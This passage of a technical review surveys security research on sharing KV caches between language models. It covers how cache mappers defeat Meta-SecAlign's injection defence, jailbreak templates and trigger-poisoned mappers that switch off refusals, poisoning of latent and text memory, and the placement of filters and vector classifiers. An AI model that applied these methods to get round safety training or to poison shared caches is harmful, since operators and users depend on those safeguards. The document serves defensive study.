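| No mapper, undefended Llama-3.1-8B read it | 31.9% | – | 19.7% | – |

On AlpacaFarm, Meta-SecAlign followed almost no planted instructions when it read everything itself. When it answered from another model's cache, it followed 26–30% of them through the four default mappers and 44.2% through the chat version of SwaT. The planted text was the same in both tests.

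The neural-network mapper fitted to chats didn't preserve the defence, despite its low rate of 1.9%. Some of the eight variants include a fake reply followed by a new instruction, and through this mapper the target refused 46–69% of those prompts outright, including the user's legitimate task. The undefended Llama's rate also dropped, to 3.2%. On TaskTracker, the same mapper gave Meta-SecAlign its highest rate, 20.1%.

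Baser and colleagues conclude that a system is only as robust as the agent that reads the content. This roughly holds for Meta-SecAlign, because the 3-billion-parameter source followed 42.7% of the AlpacaFarm instructions when it worked alone. But the conclusion slightly understates the risk the mappers add, because the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama followed 54.0% through SwaT, more than either model did alone.

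These results compare the cache with a main model that reads the untrusted text directly. They don't measure how much worse a cache is than a written summary, which is what a coding assistant gets today when it delegates its reading, and many operators would be choosing between those two. Planted instructions can survive summarization too, but the main model would at least process the summary's words itself, so its training against injection could help. The planted instructions in these tests only asked for a reply of some kind, and neither benchmark measures whether an agent would misuse its tools.

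### The control without a mapper

The last row of the table is strong evidence that mapping error isn't what defeats the defence. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, so it can use Llama's cache without conversion. Baser and colleagues had the undefended Llama read the prompt and Meta-SecAlign answer from Llama's cache. Meta-SecAlign still followed 31.9% of the planted instructions, even though there was no mapping error and it had all of its training against prompt injection.

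The undefended model followed 34.7% when it did everything itself. The share of the protection that disappeared when only the reader changed was therefore

$$\frac{31.9-0.4}{34.7-0.4}\approx 92\%.$$

The same calculation for TaskTracker gives 78%. Most of the defence therefore depends on how Meta-SecAlign encodes the prompt, not on what it does while writing the answer. The training may change the keys and values of text in the input role so that, when the model processes later tokens, it treats that text as material to work on and not as an order. An undefended reader doesn't make that change, and the defended model answers from the keys and values the reader has already computed.

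Baser and colleagues attribute the protection specifically to how the model encodes the untrusted data. Their control doesn't isolate that effect, because the undefended model read the whole prompt, including the user's task and the role markers. Some of the protection might come from how Meta-SecAlign encodes the user's task. A test could have the main model encode the trusted part itself and take only the encoded web page from another model. Baser and colleagues note that no published mapper attaches a converted segment to a cache the target already holds. They expect the defence to fail in that test too, which seems likely but is untested.

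Baser and colleagues also used mappers fitted for the undefended Llama, not for Meta-SecAlign. A mapper fitted to Meta-SecAlign's own caches, on examples with planted instructions, might learn to make some of the change that the undefended reader leaves out. They doubt that refitting alone would restore the defence, and cite the control. But nothing in the control converts the undefended model's encoding, so it is weak evidence about a mapper trained to do that.

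A study with no attacker independently supports the main conclusion. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave DeepSeek models a long list of keys and values and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, typically repeated the question and scored 0%. When it answered from the cache of the instruction-trained version, it scored 91% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens, with no change to its own weights. So a cache can carry over how its source model handled an instruction, as well as the facts in the text. This improved the base model's answers here, whereas it made Meta-SecAlign more likely to follow the wrong instruction.

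The situation in the control could also arise in ordinary use. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues propose sharing caches between fine-tuned versions of one model to save computation, and Tao and colleagues study whether a service could keep its old caches after a model update. An operator who installed an update with better injection training but kept using the previous version's caches might get little of the training's benefit for text those caches cover.

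### Harmful requests with no disguise

Baser and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests in 24 settings, combining three model families, four mapper types and two kinds of fitting text. In each family, the smaller model was the source and the larger one was the target. The source read the entire prompt except for one final formatting token, so every word of the harmful request reached the target through the mapper. The basic test used 240 plain requests from HarmBench, and both models had normal safety training. A trained classifier scored the answers, and a language model used as a second judge confirmed 782 of the 797 clearest differences across the study.

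| Source and target | Target's own success rate | Change, source with safety training | Largest rise with a template | Change, source without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +57.2 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +69.2 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +52.8 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

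(All changes are in percentage points. The template figures compare the target with itself on the same templates.)

Transfer alone significantly raised the attack success rate in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 points. In seven of those 13, the rate was also significantly higher than the source's own, so the combination was less safe than either model. The target picking up the source's weaker refusals would not explain those seven cases.

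In four of the eight Llama settings, the target became significantly safer. The largest improvement came from the linear mapper fitted to web text, which cut the success rate from 30.0% to 14.2%. In these four settings, the target refused 4.8–7.2% of safe prompts, compared with 6.8% when it read them itself, so it wasn't just refusing everything. Only two of the four improvements held up with random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token. Even so, the results show that transfer doesn't make every model more likely to comply.

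Jailbreak templates made the differences much larger. A template wraps a request in fixed wording, such as a role-play, and an attacker can copy one without knowing anything about the models. The researchers tried ten published templates. Role-play requests succeeded 26.4% of the time when Qwen3-32B read them itself and 54.7% of the time through the default linear mapper. Several templates had no effect in several settings, and none of the ten raised the success rate through the linear or CacheBridge mappers fitted to web text for Llama. Across all settings, 93 of 240 combinations of template and mapper showed a significant rise, and 79 remained significant after correcting for testing many templates.

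Mappers fitted to chats gave the larger template gains in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is awkward because an operator building a chat service would naturally fit the mapper to chats. In a separate comparison on Qwen, switching from web text to chats raised the success of role-play requests from 49.7% to 74.8%, while doubling the number of source layers raised it only to 54.1%, so the effect isn't just due to the mapper carrying more information. Ordinary chats consist mostly of an assistant being helpful, which may matter because they give the mapper few examples of the target's cache just before a refusal. Baser and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

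An attacker who knew the weights of the source, mapper and target did even better by optimising the wording of requests against all three together. This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every target through the chat version of SwaT, while the same kind of search against a target alone succeeded at most 65% of the time.

### A source or mapper that the attacker controls

Public repositories offer many copies of open models modified to stop refusing requests. An operator might install one as the reader by mistake, or rent the reading step from a company that uses one. The mapper will accept its cache because the architecture is the same. Baser and colleagues made this substitution without changing the mapper or the target, and sent plain harmful requests. The success rate on HarmBench rose in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points. On the 313 direct requests in a second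 benchmark, StrongREJECT, it rose by 16.0 to 64.9 points from native rates of 0.3–2.2%.

This includes the Llama mappers that had made the target safer. The linear mapper fitted to web text halved the success rate with the normal source but raised it by 21.3 points with the altered source. An operator who tested only the normal pair would have concluded that the handoff improved safety.

Measurements inside the target suggest that the attack works so widely because the altered source's cache makes harmful requests look much more like harmless ones along the target's refusal direction. On this scale, 0 is the target's average position for harmless prompts and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Harmful requests scored 0.71–0.72 when the target read them itself, but 0.20–0.41 when they came from the altered source's cache.

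The attacker's gain is less clear. The altered source already answers harmful requests, so the attacker needs the handoff only to get answers from the more capable target. Those answers could be quite valuable if the target is a closed model or has tools and data that the source lacks. The attack also requires access to the reading step, which makes it harder to carry out than sending a template.

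A mapper can also be malicious. Baser and colleagues poisoned the text used to fit the mappers so that a trigger in the prompt would switch off the target's refusals. With the trigger, attacks succeeded 46.7–77.1% of the time through the poisoned linear and neural-network mappers, compared with 10.0–38.3% through clean ones. In the default Qwen setting, attacks without the trigger succeeded less often through the poisoned mapper than through the clean one (about 13% against 22%), so the poisoned mapper would have looked safer in an ordinary safety test. CacheBridge resisted the poisoning best because each of its small maps has too few weights to learn the trigger without getting worse at its normal task.

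Converted caches also expose the prompt to anyone who can see them. At the target's lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position, so an observer with a public copy of the target can use them to look up the token. With the default Qwen mapper, this lookup recovered 94.6% of tokens and every sensitive field in 500 invented private records. An operator could use the same lookup to recover text for a filter to check. This should work on caches from an honest source, but a source that can write arbitrary values to the cache could make the lowest layer decode to harmless text.

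### Could damage to the model explain the results?

Every mapper made the target less capable. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by 3.0 to 14.4 points, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped by as much as 46. A model that has become worse at arithmetic may also have become worse at recognising harmful requests, in which case the problem would disappear as mappers improved.

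Baser and colleagues offer two arguments against this. Mappers that hurt GSM8K performance more, if anything, raised the success rate of plain harmful requests less, with a rank correlation of −0.40 over the 24 settings. With the same mapper, a source model without refusals raised that success rate by 16 to 48 points more than a normal source model did.

Neither argument is conclusive. The classifier counts an answer as a success only if it contains harmful content, and a badly damaged model may stop refusing but be unable to write any. That alone could produce a negative correlation. The comparison between sources shows that the source's behaviour matters a great deal, but not what causes the smaller rises with a normal source.

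Individual cases are more convincing evidence that damage can't be the general explanation. The largest rise from transfer alone was 24.6 points, for Ministral through the chat version of SwaT, and there the GSM8K score was 90.4%, slightly above the 88.0% that the target scored by itself. For injection, the control without a mapper provides even stronger evidence. Meta-SecAlign lost most of its protection when it answered from the undefended model's cache, yet it scored 65.0% on MMLU and 85.2% on GSM8K, compared with 63.8% and 87.2% normally. Damage may well contribute in some settings, such as SwaT fitted to web text for Llama, where the GSM8K score fell from 88.8% to 42.8% and the success rate rose by 13.3 points.

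It is harder to rule out when a cache passes between models repeatedly. Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests back and forth up to six times before the target answered, as might happen when a user or a router keeps changing models. Success rates rose significantly in 16 of 24 settings, by up to 38.8 points. For one pair of chat-fitted Qwen mappers, the rate rose from about 20% to 36–39% while the MMLU score stayed between 66% and 74%. The researchers interpret this as refusals weakening faster than ability.

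Their own measurements give a reason to doubt that reading. In another Qwen chain, the GSM8K score fell from about 91% to 8% after three transfers, while the MMLU score stayed at 71%. An MMLU answer takes only one token, so a model can score well and still be unable to reason through a problem. From the third transfer on, GSM8K scores fell significantly in all 24 chains. The tests also added no new conversation between transfers. In a real session, each model would add text that it had processed itself, which could restore some of its refusals or give the next mapper more to distort.

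### When the stronger model does the reading

The coding assistant has a weak reader and a strong writer, but some developers want the reverse. Reading a prompt takes less time per token than writing, so a large model could read and a small one could write. *BridgeKV* (2026) trains its mapper partly to make the small model predict the same next tokens as the large one. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) trains its mapper to match what the writer would have predicted from its own cache. This choice could matter for security because a mapper trained to imitate the reader ought to carry over more of the reader's caution, or lack of it, though refusals are not an explicit part of either objective.

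If protection against injection depends mostly on the model that reads the text, a hardened reader might protect an undefended model that answers from its cache. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the results for jailbreaks are not encouraging. When Baser and colleagues had the larger model read the text and the smaller one answer, both with normal safety training, jailbreak success rates still rose significantly in 15 of 24 settings. With the chat version of SwaT, the success rate of role-play requests on the smaller Llama rose from 7.5% to 89.9%. SwaT transfer alone also raised the rate significantly in four of six settings between different model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral), by up to 32.9 points.

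In other designs, the target also reads the text and adds the source's states to its own. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) merges the two caches, with a learned gate at each layer that controls whether the source's is used. This gives up much of the time saved, but the target still encodes the web page itself, so its training against prompt injection can still apply. Whether that training would remain effective against the added states is an open question, because CHASM, the set of tests from Baser and colleagues, covers only targets that skip the reading.

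Security tests of these merged designs would need an extra control. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a connection from a large model to a small one that also read the prompt. The gain on GSM8K was about the same when they replaced the large model's states with ones that contained nothing about the question, so training the connection had in effect fine-tuned the small model. If a merged system began to answer harmful requests, the connection's training could likewise be the cause, and replacing the source model with a safer one would then not help.

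## Can an attack persist in latent memory after its text is gone?

Suppose an assistant reads a malicious web page on Monday, and its software deletes the page when the task ends. Whether the page can still affect the assistant on Tuesday depends on what the software kept. A written note, such as a false statement that the user wants all exported files sent to a certain address, preserves the malicious content as text. If the software instead kept keys and values that the model computed after reading the page, they may retain part of the page's effect even though its text is gone.

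### Poisoned memory in words

Researchers know much more about attacks on memory stored as text. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. They hid a payload in a document to make the assistant save a false note, then started new conversations without the document. They measured separately how often the assistant saved the note, how often the memory system retrieved it, and how often the assistant acted on it after retrieval.

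The models differed most in how often they saved the false note. When the note was meant to change an agent's actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved it 91.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6.5%. If a later task was related to the note, the memory system retrieved the note 94–98% of the time, and agents acted on a retrieved note in 60–89% of cases. (The paper's introduction calls 60–89% the retrieval rate, but its results report it as the rate of use.) For unrelated tasks, retrieval fell to 13–18% and use to 6–17%. Across saving, retrieval and use, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

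A defender can read and search such notes and delete a false one, but the problem still isn't easy. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,227 test cases, including some where several records do harm only in combination and others where a record stays dormant until a certain context appears. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. With latent memory, even a defender who knows which web page was malicious may not know which stored vectors it affected.

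### How deleted text leaves a trace

Suppose a model reads a malicious text and then a harmless passage, and the system saves only the passage's part of the KV cache. Because of attention, position $j$ comes out of the first layer (leaving out some intermediate steps) as

$$h_j=e_j+\sum_{i\le j}a_{ji}\,v_i,$$

where $e_j$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the value at an earlier position and $a_{ji}$ is the attention it receives. The second layer computes its key and value for position $j$ from $h_j$. If $j$ lies in the harmless passage, this sum already includes the values of the malicious text. Deleting that text's own keys and values afterwards doesn't take them back out of the sum.

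*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* defines the trace as a difference between two caches of the same retained text $R_2$:

$$\Delta=C(R_2\mid R_1)-C(R_2).$$

The model computes the first cache after reading the discarded text $R_1$ and the second without reading it. *HijackKV* reports that different preceding text typically changes a passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. Any earlier text leaves such a trace, so a large $\Delta$ is not evidence of an attack. An attacker has to make the trace push the model towards a particular result.

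Looking up the tokens from the cache's lowest layer may not expose the attack either. The lookup would return the harmless passage, because the malicious text affects only the layers above.

Ordinary prefix caching avoids this problem because any malicious text that shaped the cache must also be in the new request. The problem arises in systems that reuse a passage's cache after different text, or that drop earlier text but keep the cache entries for the text that followed it.

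### Caches reused for later questions

*HijackKV* names LMCache as a commercial platform that reuses a passage's cache wherever the passage reappears. The attacker puts a short optimised string before a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. When a later user sends the passage with a question, the platform reuses the stored cache, even though the string is not in that user's request and the passage is unchanged.

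The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. On average, the attack changed the answer given to the later user 94% of the time. It met the stricter goal of making the model give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time (an average calculated here from the paper's results). The effect faded with distance, but with 2,048 unrelated tokens between the passage and the question, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time.

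Attacks written in ordinary language succeeded much less often. In a test where the optimised string always succeeded, a plain instruction to give the attacker's answer succeeded 17.5% of the time, and a longer piece of misinformation 23.5%. A random string of the same length as the optimised one never worked. The strong results therefore depend on optimisation against a copy of the model. They may also depend on how long the attacker optimises, since HijackKV succeeded only 2–68% of the time in the later study of reasoning caches, where its optimisation budget was limited.

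That later study, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, shows how an attacker could do better with natural language. It concerns systems that save the caches of earlier answers and retrieve them for similar questions, so the model can build on earlier work. Through an ordinary chat, the attacker gets the model to produce misleading reasoning and then a normal-looking response. The system discards the reasoning and stores the response's cache in a log shared with other users.

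When a later user asked the same question, the attack succeeded 40–79% of the time across three models and three benchmarks. For related questions, which the system had to match to the stored caches, the rate was 16–46%. A widely used prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the retained responses. The researchers built the log from attack examples, so the 16–46% range doesn't show how often a system would retrieve a poisoned cache from a log full of benign ones.

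However, the response that remained in the text was designed to contain the attacker's wrong answer, which could mislead a model without any trace of the discarded reasoning. To separate the two effects, the researchers computed caches for the same response with and without the reasoning before it. The attack succeeded more often with the reasoning for every model and benchmark. Changing the target of the reasoning also changed which answer the model later favoured, so the trace steered the model towards a particular answer rather than just adding noise.

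The attack seems to depend heavily on the retained words. A simpler version, which used misleading reasoning but placed no requirements on the response that followed, succeeded 0–12% of the time on the two programming benchmarks, compared with 40–77% for the full attack. It succeeded 13–29% of the time on a multiple-choice science test, but the models sometimes chose the attacker's option without any attack. Discarded reasoning can clearly strengthen an attack that is still partly visible. There is less evidence that ordinary language can carry an attack through a cache when the retained text contains no sign of it.

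### Effects reproduced in caches passed between agents

Agents built on the same model can also use caches as a shared working memory, as in the system by Zou and colleagues. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this system to test whether vectors alone could reproduce the effect of a malicious text. They ran it with four Qwen3-4B agents, which acted as planner, critic, refiner and final judge.

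Text attacks on one agent at a time cut the system's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 87% to between 21% and 35%. The researchers then compared the agents' internal states in clean and attacked runs, estimated the typical change, and added it to the states in clean runs. With one method that needs no training, changing the cache between the planner and critic lowered accuracy to 43%, although no malicious text was present. The same method did less damage when applied to an agent's own hidden states, lowering accuracy to 69% at worst.

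Some of the errors matched those from the original text attack. One problem asks how many grams of chips a person can eat with 200 calories left, when a serving has 250 calories and weighs 60 grams. The clean system answered 48 grams. After the text attack, it assumed that only whole servings counted and answered zero. With the altered hidden states and no attack text in the prompt, it made the same false assumption and gave the same answer.

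Adding numbers to a cache could lower accuracy simply by damaging it, so Wang and colleagues compared their attack directions with random ones at the same layer and strength. They also tried directions taken from the difference between ordinary successes and ordinary mistakes. These are the accuracies on GSM8K when they changed both keys and values:

| Altered cache | Attack direction | Random directions, average | Direction from ordinary mistakes |
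|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to critic | 43.4% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Critic to refiner | 48.7% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Refiner to judge | 49.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% |

General damage explains little of the drop at the first two handoffs. It may explain more at the third, where random directions also lowered accuracy and their results varied widely. Several control runs scored above the clean system's 87%, which suggests that the clean figure comes from a somewhat different set of problems, so the controls are probably the better baseline. The researchers also checked for invalid outputs. Most settings produced very few, including many that lowered accuracy a lot, and the researchers did not count settings that broke the output as evidence of a successful attack.

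The 43% is a best case for the attacker, because Wang and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and reported the strongest setting that still produced valid output. Across all valid settings where this method changed both keys and values, accuracy averaged 74%, with a median of 81%. They also tested the random directions only at settings chosen to suit the attack direction, which favours the attack in the comparison. But when they applied their best settings for the handoffs to new problems without further tuning, 92% of the drop remained, so the result doesn't just reflect settings that happened to suit one set of problems.

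A learned method did far more damage, cutting accuracy to 3% at one handoff. But it is weaker evidence that an attack persists after its text is gone, because the researchers trained its vectors directly to make wrong answers more likely, whereas the training-free methods only summarise how the text attack had moved the agents' states.

Even those methods don't show that an attack persists on its own, because the researchers themselves saved the text's effect and put it back into later runs. An attacker would need the same access to the agents' internal states, for example through a compromised cache service. The experiment also measured wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks, data theft and misuse of tools. It is good evidence that vectors can carry the effect of a malicious text, but not that an agent will keep following instructions from a deleted web page.

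### A malicious agent that writes to shared memory

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a more direct way for bad content to enter shared memory. In its system, several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short visible statement and its full KV cache, and the coordinator combines them into an answer. In normal operation, Qwen3-4B answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right with caches and 23.1% with text messages, but a difference of this size could be due to chance in so small a test.

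The researchers then made one specialist per question malicious, so that it argued for a plausible wrong answer. Exact accuracy fell from 32.3% to 23.1%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the coordinator chose the attacker's answer for 27 of the 65 questions. The researchers also reran 16 questions with different combinations of specialists. On 10 of them, including the malicious specialist's cache made the attacker's answer more likely overall, which is some evidence that the cache itself helped to steer the coordinator.

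Cruder changes did much more harm. Replacing part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, or greatly enlarging the numbers there, reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing their direction had almost no effect. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, random numbers reduced accuracy only from 41.5% to 20.0%, but enlarged numbers still reduced it to zero. A verifier that read the specialists' visible statements couldn't detect these changes, because the statements stayed plausible.

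As with the attacks on soft compressors, destroying information is easier than planting a chosen answer. The crude attacks show that one bad cache can overwhelm several good ones, but a system that suddenly gets everything wrong is likely to be noticed. The plausible falsehood had a moderate effect and would be harder to notice. Authenticating caches would not stop it, because the specialist itself produced the misleading cache.

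Both studies of agents tested memory within a single task, so they provide little evidence of how long an effect would last. In all the cache tests in this section, the same model computed and used the cache. A saved cache normally becomes useless when an operator changes models, whereas any model can read a written note. Changing models is only partial protection, however, because Baser and colleagues found that a mapper can carry planted instructions into a different model's cache.

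### Trained memory modules

A system can also train a separate component to produce memory vectors. *MemGen* (2025) describes one called a memory weaver. While an agent works, the weaver takes the agent's current hidden states $H$ and generates a fixed number of memory vectors,

$$M=W_\theta(H),\qquad M\in\mathbb{R}^{K\times d},$$

where $K$ is the number of vectors, $d$ is their dimension and $\theta$ stands for the weaver's trained weights. The agent then continues with these vectors in its context. The weaver's knowledge of past tasks is mainly in its weights, but a developer can combine it with a memory that stores and retrieves records.

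Malicious text in the current context, such as a web page, changes $H$, so it may change the vectors that the weaver produces during the same task. To affect later tasks after the context is gone, the text would have to enter the experience on which developers train the weaver, or a record that the system retrieves. No published study seems to have tested either effect directly in MemGen or similar trained memory modules.

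In the closest test of the training route, *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) linked agents by training small components that convert one model's hidden states into soft tokens for another, without changing the models. Training on harmless data alone made the systems less safe. On a 0–100 scale of compliance with harmful requests, the average over three system designs was about 7 when the agents exchanged text and 27.9 when they used the trained links.

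The researchers then added 212 harmful requests with harmful answers to 1,904 ordinary training examples, poisoning about 10% of the data. The average score rose to 58.2. The harmful examples were no longer in any agent's context, but they still affected every later request that passed through the links. The poisoning was hard to notice in one design, a pair of agents, because its accuracy on a maths benchmark fell by only 1.4 percentage points. In the design that combined several experts, accuracy fell by 44.8 points.

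A trained memory module might be vulnerable in the same way, since it also turns hidden states into vectors for a model whose weights stay fixed. But the poisoned examples trained the links to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. Planting one specific instruction, such as sending a certain user's files to an attacker, may require more examples or not work at all.

*Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows that a small trained memory can change a model's refusals for as long as it is attached. The model stores snapshots of its internal state and selects among them as it reads. Its developers added a learned "Safety State" to this memory and left the rest of the model unchanged. They report that it reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by 42.3% in a version with 4 billion parameters and 52.3% in one with 35 billion. It works without a safety instruction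 in the prompt. A harmful state might weaken refusals by the same mechanism, but the developers tested only the protective one.

Text alone can do lasting damage to another kind of latent memory. Mamba models compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size, which they update with each new token, instead of keeping separate keys and values for every token. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that short pieces of text, written without access to the model's weights, can overwrite this state. *CLASP* (2026) explains that the state shrinks rapidly over a few steps, and the model can no longer recover what it read earlier.

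The attack also made later prompt injections more successful in Jamba-1.7-Mini, a commercial model that combines Mamba and transformer layers. The lasting effect here is lost information, not a stored command. If that information includes the operator's instructions, a later injection has less to override.

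## Should the filter run before compression, after it, or both?

Keys and values can carry the effect of a web page after the system has deleted its text, so a text filter has to read the page before then. But edits that look harmless in the text can still make a compressor drop something important, and an operator can only detect that by examining the compressed result. A system that compresses untrusted text therefore needs both checks, and an agent with tools also needs one on its actions. A filter can run at five points:

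| Position | What the filter can check | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Every word the attacker wrote | Damage that occurs during compression, and vectors that never had a text | A full reading of the text |
| Inside the compressor | The text and the compressor's internal states | Vectors from any other source | Special training for the compressor |
| Compressed vectors | Exactly what the model will receive | Content the compressor discarded | Little computation, but a separate classifier for each compressor |
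| Decoded text | A readable version of the vectors | Decoding errors, and vectors whose effect differs from their text | Writing out the text one token at a time |
| Output or actions | The result, however the attack arrived | Wrong answers that look normal, and effects outside the system | A check at every step, after the model has already read the attack |

### What a text filter could do in principle

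A filter with access to the source text can reach any verdict that a filter on the compressed vectors can. Let $x$ be a document, $C$ a fixed compressor and $Z=C(x)$ the resulting vectors. Suppose someone has built a detector $D$ that takes $Z$ and decides whether to block the document. A text filter $F$ can run the compressor itself and then apply the same detector:

$$F(x)=D(C(x)).$$

The two agree on every document, so the best possible text filter is at least as good as the best possible detector on vectors. The best detector can be worse, because the compressor may turn two different texts into the same vectors. $F$ can then block one text and allow the other, while $D$ must treat them alike.

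A filter that runs before compression can check text that the compressor later discards. This is less of an advantage if the aim is only to predict what the model will do, because discarded text can't affect a model that receives only the vectors. The text still matters to an operator who wants to know that someone attempted an attack, or whose system may later use the full document.

The filter also needs to check all the text used to compute the vectors. In the HijackKV attack, a filter that checked only the reused passage would find nothing wrong, because the attacker's string came before that passage.

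The argument also doesn't show which filter is easier to build. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) warns that neural networks may struggle to learn from compressed representations even when these retain the necessary information, but its own experiments showed the opposite. A developer might therefore get a better detector by training on vectors, even though an ideal text filter could do as well.

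### Real filters don't run the compressor

Most text filters look for signs of an attack, such as a command or garbled wording. Liu and colleagues point out that the edits in *CompressionAttack* need not contain a command.

Liu and colleagues tested five detectors on these edits, using LLMLingua and ICAE as the compressors. The defender had only the text that enters the compressor. Two detectors looked for high perplexity, either over the whole text or over short windows. Two more, StruQ and SecAlign, were models trained to resist prompt injection, which took the place of the main model. The last was GPT-5, which judged whether the text was natural and coherent and fitted its apparent purpose. The ranges below cover all versions of each attack on both tasks:

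| Detector | HardCom edits flagged | SoftCom edits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole text | 0–12% | 2–13% |
| Perplexity, windows | 0–13% | 4–17% |
| StruQ | 2–10% | 2–9% |
| SecAlign | 2–5% | 2–10% |
| GPT-5 | 2–17% | 4–10% |

No detector flagged more than 17% of the edits in any test. Neither perplexity check flagged any of the HardCom edits meant to suppress a product, which were the most successful kind. Some published edits look odd, such as a slash in the middle of "ImageNet", but ordinary web pages contain many typos too.

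These results are weaker evidence than they look because Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rates. A perplexity check with a lower threshold would have flagged more edits, along with an unknown number of harmless documents. StruQ and SecAlign were trained to resist planted commands, so they have little to react to in an edit without one. Most importantly, no detector could compare the compressed version with the original. The tests show that existing filters fail at this task, but they don't show whether a filter that ran the compressor would also fail.

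Training on typical attacks can also make a defence refuse harmless requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign on prompts that contained two harmless questions. On one benchmark, the StruQ version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The undefended model refused the second 4% of the time. Adding one word that is common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. Meta-SecAlign's developers had seen a similar problem with position.

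Reliance on such patterns would explain why the defended models reject harmless text that resembles their training attacks and accept harmful edits that don't.

### Some vectors have no source text

The information argument doesn't apply when nobody computed the vectors from text, as with soft tokens that an attacker optimised directly or the states of agents that reason in vectors. The operator then has no text $x$ to filter. The sender could attach a harmless text, but that helps only if the operator can confirm that the vectors came from it.

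A system can also create this problem by compressing a document before any safety check. Nguyen and Lin warn that document-upload and retrieval systems may work in this order. In this case the system receives the document as text, so the operator can avoid the problem by filtering each document on arrival. If the system stores the compressed version and reuses it, it needs to run that check only once. The added computation is harder to justify when the system compresses each document again for every question.

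### Compressors trained to help the defender

Compression can also make an attack easier to recognise. The compressor in *SecurityLingua* is a small transformer trained on about 221,000 examples, nearly half of them malicious, to keep the words that express what the user wants. It scores each word of a prompt and keeps those that score above 0.5. In one example, it reduced a long role-play set in a detective novel to a single request for a plan to sell illegal goods online.

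The system puts this short version in the system prompt and leaves the user's prompt unchanged, so the main model receives both. The compressor only has to make the request plain, because the main model's own safety training handles refusals.

In tests of four kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, SecurityLingua cut the average success rate from 35% without a defence to 1%. The next best defence, which checks many shortened versions of each prompt, reduced it to 4%, and a classifier that blocks suspected jailbreaks reduced it to 6%. The most effective attack uses random search to improve its wording, and SecurityLingua cut its success rate from 78–93% to 3–5%.

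SecurityLingua added an average of 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt, while checking the shortened versions took about 9,000 extra tokens. SecurityLingua caused no refusals on four benchmarks of ordinary questions, and GPT-4's average accuracy on them rose from 69.7% to 72.0%.

These are good results, but they come from older models and from standard attacks that did not target the compressor. HardCom showed that an attacker can influence which words a compressor keeps, so an attack adapted to SecurityLingua might succeed more often. The tests covered jailbreaks written by users but not instructions planted in documents. Because the original prompt stays in place, SecurityLingua makes the context about 11% longer. An operator who wants a shorter context still needs a second compressor, which has its own weaknesses.

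Some methods build protection into the compressor itself. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (2026) reports that a safety-aware method of merging KV cache entries reduced attack success to 0% with little overhead. Such protection covers only the vectors that the protected compressor produces.

### Classifiers on vectors and internal states

A filter can also work on the compressed vectors directly. As part of their method for correcting vectors, Nguyen and Lin trained a small classifier that estimates whether each of ICAE's memory vectors $m_k$ encodes unsafe intent:

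$$p_k=\sigma(w^{\top}m_k).$$

The classifier's estimate controls how strongly the method changes each vector. When the researchers removed the classifier and changed all vectors equally, the models, especially Llama-2, refused many harmless prompts. With the classifier, they refused more harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones. So the memory still contained enough information to tell most harmful prompts from harmless ones, even where the model had stopped refusing harmful prompts.

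Such a classifier needs only one short calculation per vector. But Nguyen and Lin report only its effect on refusals, not its own error rate. They also trained and evaluated it on requests from the same generated collection. They did not test whether a similar classifier could find an instruction planted in a compressed document.

Researchers know more about classifiers that read a model's hidden states while it processes ordinary text. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts separate in these states at many layers, including in Mamba models. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) cites earlier work that found attacks can be easier to separate in hidden states than in the surface text. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes T3, a detector that needs no examples of attacks because it models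 acceptable prompts and flags whatever falls outside that range.

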